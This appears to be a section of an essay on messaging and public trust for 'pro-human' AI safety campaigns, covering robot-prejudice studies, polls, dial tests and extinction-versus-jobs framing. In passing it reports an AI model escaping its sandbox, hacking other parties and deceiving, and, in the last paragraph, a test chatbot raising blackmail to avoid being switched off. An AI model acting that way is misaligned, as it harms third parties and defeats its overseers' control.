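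In another study, 599 people rated how they would feel about an immigrant, or someone of another race, religion or sexual orientation, as their boss, their doctor, a politician, a military commander or their child's spouse. Half of them also rated a humanoid robot for the same roles, and this half gave the human groups about 8 points more on a 100-point scale than the other half did. The higher ratings might reflect reduced prejudice, or the human groups might just have looked better in comparison with a robot. Participants didn't rate members of their own group, so the extra points may have come from a more generous use of the scale.

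The fourth study partly answers this objection because it measured a gap between groups. In it, 729 people acted as treasurer of an imaginary community and divided bonuses averaging $100 among workers whose photographs they saw. When all the workers were human, participants gave Black workers $4.67 less than white workers on average. When some of the workers were robots, the gap shrank to $1.29. The gap between white and Asian workers also shrank, but the change was not statistically significant. The bonuses were hypothetical, and the differences were small.

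The last two studies tested the explanation. In the first, people who wrote about the growing robot workforce sorted about one more group, out of twelve, into the same box as themselves than people who wrote about breakfast or an anxious moment, but they were no less prejudiced. Jackson and colleagues suspected that the unusual sorting task had distracted participants, so they tried again with 607 people and a simpler measure of closeness to humanity. This time, thinking about robots increased both closeness to humanity and acceptance of other groups, by about the same amount among white, Black and Hispanic participants. However, the text shown to the robot group asked readers how they might feel about other humans if robots became more common, which largely revealed the hypothesis.

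Averaged over all the studies, the effect was small (*d* = 0.26). It fits Kim and McGill's finding that an emotional robot with obviously superhuman powers made people dehumanize others less. But when Jackson and colleagues compared 37 countries, they found that those that had automated fastest over 42 years had also become more openly prejudiced, partly because of rising unemployment. The researchers suggest that people may feel closer to each other when they think of robots as a rival group, and more hostile when they think of automation as an economic change that leaves them competing for jobs.

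The VICE article *No, Robots Aren't Going to Save Us From Racism* objects that, as any person of color knows, fighting racism isn't that simple. This is a reasonable objection to expecting robots to fight racism, but a campaign needs only enough cooperation for, say, a union organizer and an evangelical pastor to agree on a bill. However, the experiments didn't test whether thinking about robots helps political opponents cooperate, or whether calling oneself "pro-human" makes anyone more trustworthy. And a campaign that dwells on lost jobs could remind people of their human competitors as easily as of their common humanity.

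### Whom "pro-human" language leaves out

An in-group needs outsiders, and not all of the outsiders in this case are machines.

Transhumanists have the clearest reason to feel unwelcome. The declaration warns that "an influential fringe even advocates altering or replacing humanity itself", but altering and replacing are very different aims. Many people who hope to end aging or improve their minds would fight anyone who tried to replace them. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group that endorsed the declaration, went further at the launch. Hardin quotes him accusing Silicon Valley and the federal government of "a transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families".

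Toscano's side could make the serious reply that a technology for altering people would change family life and childhood for everyone, including those who never asked for it. But the hope itself may not be "fringe". In the Bryson Gillette poll, 58 percent of adults considered ending disease, aging and death a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 53 percent said the same of expanding human capabilities and consciousness. Most people presumably like the idea of curing disease more than merging with a computer, and the poll described both in rather flattering terms. Still, a campaign that treats every wish to change the human condition as a plot against humanity could lose some ordinary supporters along with the transhumanists.

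Advocates of AI welfare might accept half of the declaration's clause on personhood. The clause says that nobody should design AI systems "such that they deserve personhood", which people who fear creating machines that can suffer may also want. But it also says that AI systems must never receive legal personhood. If a company ignored the first rule and built a being that deserved rights, the second rule would deny it those rights.

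Kurt Gray, who worked on the robot experiments, said in a Sentience Institute interview, *Kurt Gray on human-robot interaction and mind perception* (2022), that nobody can imagine what it is like to be an AI, and that this may reduce our sympathy for AIs. He imagined a person reasoning that AIs could be subjugated "because they're not like me". The contrast with machines may make humans kinder to each other, but it could also make them harsher to machines, which would matter a great deal if any machines could feel.

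Supporters of the clause can also reply, with good reason, that comparing robots to slaves and other people who were denied rights dehumanizes those people. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute has published this view, along with the argument that ethics should center on human welfare even if somebody calls this anthropocentric. Emily Bender objects on similar grounds to comparing language models with disabled people. A person can hold this view about today's machines and still want to reconsider if the evidence about their inner lives changes, but the declaration doesn't allow for that.

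Many of the declaration's rules restrict AI companies, and one would make executives criminally liable for catastrophic harm or for certain systems aimed at children. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, called the pro-human movement "an immune response" to a reckless race to replace humans. The metaphor compares the race to a disease, and a listener could extend it to the people running the race. This is far milder than the propaganda in Rwanda, but disease imagery is odd in a movement for human dignity. AI developers can still join the movement. Employees of several leading companies signed the statement on superintelligence, and most AI companies would say they accept the principle "keep humans in control."

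According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, political groups funded by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump accuse the "doomers" of holding back American progress and promoting rules that would favor Anthropic. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's negative view of AI. Some rich donors who funded AI safety work also invested early in Anthropic. But people can want a law for good reasons even if a company would profit from it, and Bannon and the teachers' union have no obvious motive to help Anthropic.

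Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told the newspaper that the money on both sides has polarized the field. As a result, she said, policymakers now see AI safety as something to embrace or resist, while damage to civil rights gets too little attention. Her organization still endorsed the declaration, perhaps because joining a broad coalition seemed a better way to draw attention to that damage than staying out.

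### Polls about trust

A broad coalition won't help campaigners much if the public doesn't believe them. The most detailed evidence on trust is about AI scientists and comes from Walter, Ophir and colleagues' *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (2025). The paper uses national surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, in which US adults responded to 13 statements about scientists on a scale from 1 to 5. The surveys asked about AI scientists and scientists in general in February 2024 (1,555 people) and February 2025 (1,716), and about climate scientists in November 2023 (1,538).

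The table gives some of the averages. Higher numbers are more favorable, so a low score for unintended consequences means people think the scientists cause them.

| Quality | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
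| Don't cut corners | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.12 |
| Benefit me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |

Walter and colleagues emphasize prudence, because AI scientists got their lowest score for unintended consequences. But the gap between AI scientists and scientists in general was slightly larger for trustworthiness, and small for cutting corners. People seem to think AI scientists are competent and about as careful as other scientists, but that the results of their work may be bad for everyone else.

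How this affects safety advocates depends on whom respondents had in mind. Those who took "AI scientists" to mean engineers at OpenAI may welcome a critic of the company, while those who took it to mean anyone with a doctorate in the subject may also distrust Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another prominent signatory. The surveys had no questions about people who warn of AI's dangers.

The small gap between liberals' and conservatives' ratings of AI scientists is encouraging for coalition builders. On the combined scale, the gap was 0.28 points in 2025, whereas liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did, and scientists in general 0.85 points higher. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*, Walter says AI has not become politicized in the United States, "at least not yet".

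The Future of Life Institute's survey comes closest to measuring trust in advocates. Between 29 September and 5 October 2025, the communications firm Bryson Gillette asked 2,000 adults whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety. The most trusted sources included AI researchers at universities, international bodies, AI researchers at nonprofits and independent technology journalists, while one in five respondents trusted nobody.

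Thirty-five percent of people who had never used AI trusted nobody, as did 29 percent of conservatives and 30 percent of those who were very concerned about AI's long-term impact. The last figure should worry safety advocates, since very concerned people ought to be the easiest to recruit. Some of them may have concluded that everybody who talks about AI is promoting their own interests.

The phrase "AI researchers at nonprofits" also leaves out many of the advocates the public hears from, such as campaigners, authors and former employees of AI companies. A respondent who trusts a nonprofit researcher may feel differently about a protester blocking OpenAI's door. The institute that released the survey is a nonprofit that campaigns on AI, so it had an interest in the result. Respondents had also just read descriptions of advanced AI that mentioned both critics' warnings of "extreme risks"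 and the enormous benefits that proponents expect.

AI companies do poorly on a similar question. In a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, 42 percent thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33 percent thought they did. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports these figures from research by the Seismic Foundation, which works on public communication about AI risk and employs two of the paper's authors. But people who distrust AI companies don't necessarily trust the companies' critics.

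Other recent polls measured fears about AI and support for policies, but not trust in the people who promote either. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026) reports that 80 percent of likely voters, including 73 percent of Trump voters and 89 percent of Harris voters, preferred a "pro-human" vision, while 10 percent preferred a fast and lightly regulated one. The pro-human option combined human control with protection for children, privacy and legal accountability, so a voter who cared about only one of these had little choice but to pick it. The result for superintelligence alone is more useful, with 69 percent supporting a prohibition until it is safe and 9 percent opposing one.

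Researchers who were not campaigning on AI have also found public unease about it. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), 64 percent of adults thought AI would make it too difficult to say what is human and what is not, which may help explain the appeal of "pro-human" slogans. But only about a quarter agreed that creating AI is wrong regardless of its benefits. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), 65 percent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 53 percent of Republicans.

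| Survey | Who ran or paid for it | Who answered | Did it ask about people who warn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walter and colleagues | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,555 adults in February 2024; 1,716 in February 2025 | No, about AI scientists |
| Bryson Gillette | Future of Life Institute | 2,000 adults, September–October 2025 | Partly, about AI researchers at nonprofits |
| Eom and colleagues | University of Wisconsin–Madison, with money from its alumni research foundation, the John Templeton Foundation and the Morgridge Institute | 2,519 adults, October 2025 | No, about AI and research on it |
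| Future of Life Institute | Future of Life Institute | 1,004 likely voters, February 2026 | No, about policies and companies |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,330 adult citizens, February–March 2026 | No, about AI and the government |

Most Americans therefore agree with much of what safety advocates ask for. But people often support a policy without thinking highly of its advocates, and these polls barely measure whether Americans trust the people who warn about AI.

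### Dial tests in the summer of 2026

In a dial test, people listen to a message and turn a dial up or down to show how much they like it. The consultancy Engagious used dial tests in two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, held on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) does not name the client or give the number of participants or the scores, so its findings are better treated as suggestions than as measurements.

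In July, participants heard a scripted argument that they should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. Engagious doesn't explain the difference. Conservatives may have suspected these men of exaggerating to make their products seem powerful, or wondered why anyone so worried would keep building AI.

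In August, the script replaced the three executives with an account of a real incident. An OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, hacked other parties, including the AI company Hugging Face, and acted deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of this, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that risks that had sounded speculative in July now seemed real.

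Citing an incident, such as a break-in, instead of a prediction helps advocates a lot when many people have never heard of them. Listeners have to trust an advocate's judgment to accept a prediction, but they can accept that a break-in happened just by believing a report that other people can check.

The two rounds also differed in other ways. Engagious rewrote the script between them, and the new version admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction. Participants responded by bringing up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The admission may have made skeptics feel less foolish for listening, which may explain part of the improvement. A proper test would randomly assign people to hear the executives' warnings, hear about the incident, hear both or hear neither, with everything else the same.

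Engagious also changed one of its complaints about present-day AI. "AI is making people dumber" did badly in July because people who used AI didn't think it was making *them* dumber. In August, "AI is dehumanizing" scored much better, especially among liberals. Calling AI dehumanizing accuses the technology and lets listeners see themselves as people whose dignity is under threat, while saying it makes people dumber insults listeners or their friends. This comparison has the same weakness as the other one, since the two phrases appeared in different scripts in different months. But it fits the idea that critics of AI lose support when they belittle the people who use it.

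Participants in July supported six proposed regulations whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Conservatives in both rounds preferred specific rules, such as a switch to turn off an AI in a crisis, to "more regulation" in general. Some conservative men worried that China would ignore any limits the United States accepted, and most of these men wanted a binding international agreement. An advocate may do better with these men by explaining how a treaty would work than by describing the end of the world more vividly.

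### Talking about extinction or about jobs

Trippenbach and colleagues think that advocates who want a mass movement should mostly stop leading with extinction. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person saw four messages at a time, chose the most and least persuasive, and repeated this 15 times with different sets. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating every message highly. A message chosen equally often as most and least persuasive scores about zero.

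Jobs did best on average, followed by children. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups, but it ranked fourth of the six among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons. People avoid thinking about their own death, they underestimate how fast exponential growth will be, and they engage more with dangers they can connect to their own lives. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested any of these explanations for AI. They also discuss a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that affected both public opinion and policy. They argue that nuclear destruction wasn't abstract to its viewers, who knew about Hiroshima and in many cases remembered the Second World War. If that is right, warnings about AI could become more persuasive as real incidents accumulate, which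 is roughly what Engagious found the following summer.

The test has limits that matter for its main recommendation. The method only ranks messages against each other, so existential risk could come last and still persuade many people. The test also used only three sentences about extinction, a small sample of what could be said. The mental health theme did poorly largely because of one strange message about an AI therapist, and without it the theme scored about zero. A single bad sentence could have lowered another theme's score in the same way. Finally, people who choose a message in a survey may not act on it by, for example, phoning a senator. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

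A study at Harvard seems to point the other way. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to hear Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, talk for 13 minutes, discuss objections with a moderator for 35 and then take questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 people who completed surveys before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similar disaster, if companies went largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Nine of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them.

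The audience was unusual. Before Soares spoke, 93 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 poll, 70 percent of US voters agreed with the same statement, and in a 2024 survey, only about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates did. People who choose to attend a talk about human extinction are probably more willing than most to think about it. The comparison also leaves out half of those who attended, there was no control group, and nobody checked whether the change lasted a week. Soares was also an author of the study, and his co-author, Greg Kestin, was the moderator.

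The study still shows that newcomers who agree to listen don't always recoil from the subject, though Trippenbach and colleagues fear most people will. Hou and colleagues' experiment supports this with readers who hadn't chosen to attend an event, since articles about catastrophic AI risk made them think worse of AI's effect on society. Extinction may also need more than a slogan, and an hour of argument with a moderator who raises objections is very different from one sentence in a list of four.

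But believing in a danger and caring about it politically are separate things. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It found that 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, yet only 6 percent of all voters listed AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of voters believed in the danger and left it off their list. (The poll didn't ask whom they trusted about AI.)

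This supports Trippenbach and colleagues' view that persuading people of the risk isn't enough. But it also counts against their alternative, because worry about jobs and children was already widespread in 2025, and AI still wasn't a leading issue for most voters a year later. Voters who are anxious about their jobs may name "the economy" as their concern and never think of AI as a separate political issue. Jain and his colleagues suspect that opinion will shift quickly only when people feel the effects themselves, and one of them worries that it will take a crisis.

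Trippenbach and colleagues hope that laws passed because of everyday harms will also reduce the larger risks. Pressure over chatbots and teenage suicide, for instance, could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, which would also help against a dangerous superintelligence. They concede that the same pressure could equally lead only to age limits on chatbots.

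Their strategy also creates a trust problem that their test couldn't detect. An advocate who worries most about extinction but talks only about jobs leaves out her main reason for speaking. Critics who group safety advocates with successionists already suspect the advocates of hiding what they want. A listener who joins a campaign to protect children and later finds that its organizers mostly care about superintelligence may feel used, even if everything they said about children was true. An advocate can avoid this fairly easily by talking about jobs first and then adding that she worries about something worse. The message that worked in Engagious's second round followed a similar order, moving from present harms to a real incident and then to catastrophe.

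Safety groups face a similar choice when they pay other people to speak for them. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026. An episode of the popular science show *SciShow* that it sponsored got 1.8 million, according to the same report. Hank Green, the show's star, said he leaned toward thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". A viewer might trust the episode more because its presenter isn't convinced of the group's position, or less because the group paid for it.

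Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told an audience of creators about one that had flopped. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the video covered a test at Anthropic in which a chatbot raised the possibility of blackmailing people to keep them from switching it off. Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. The view count doesn't show how many of those people would believe his next warning.
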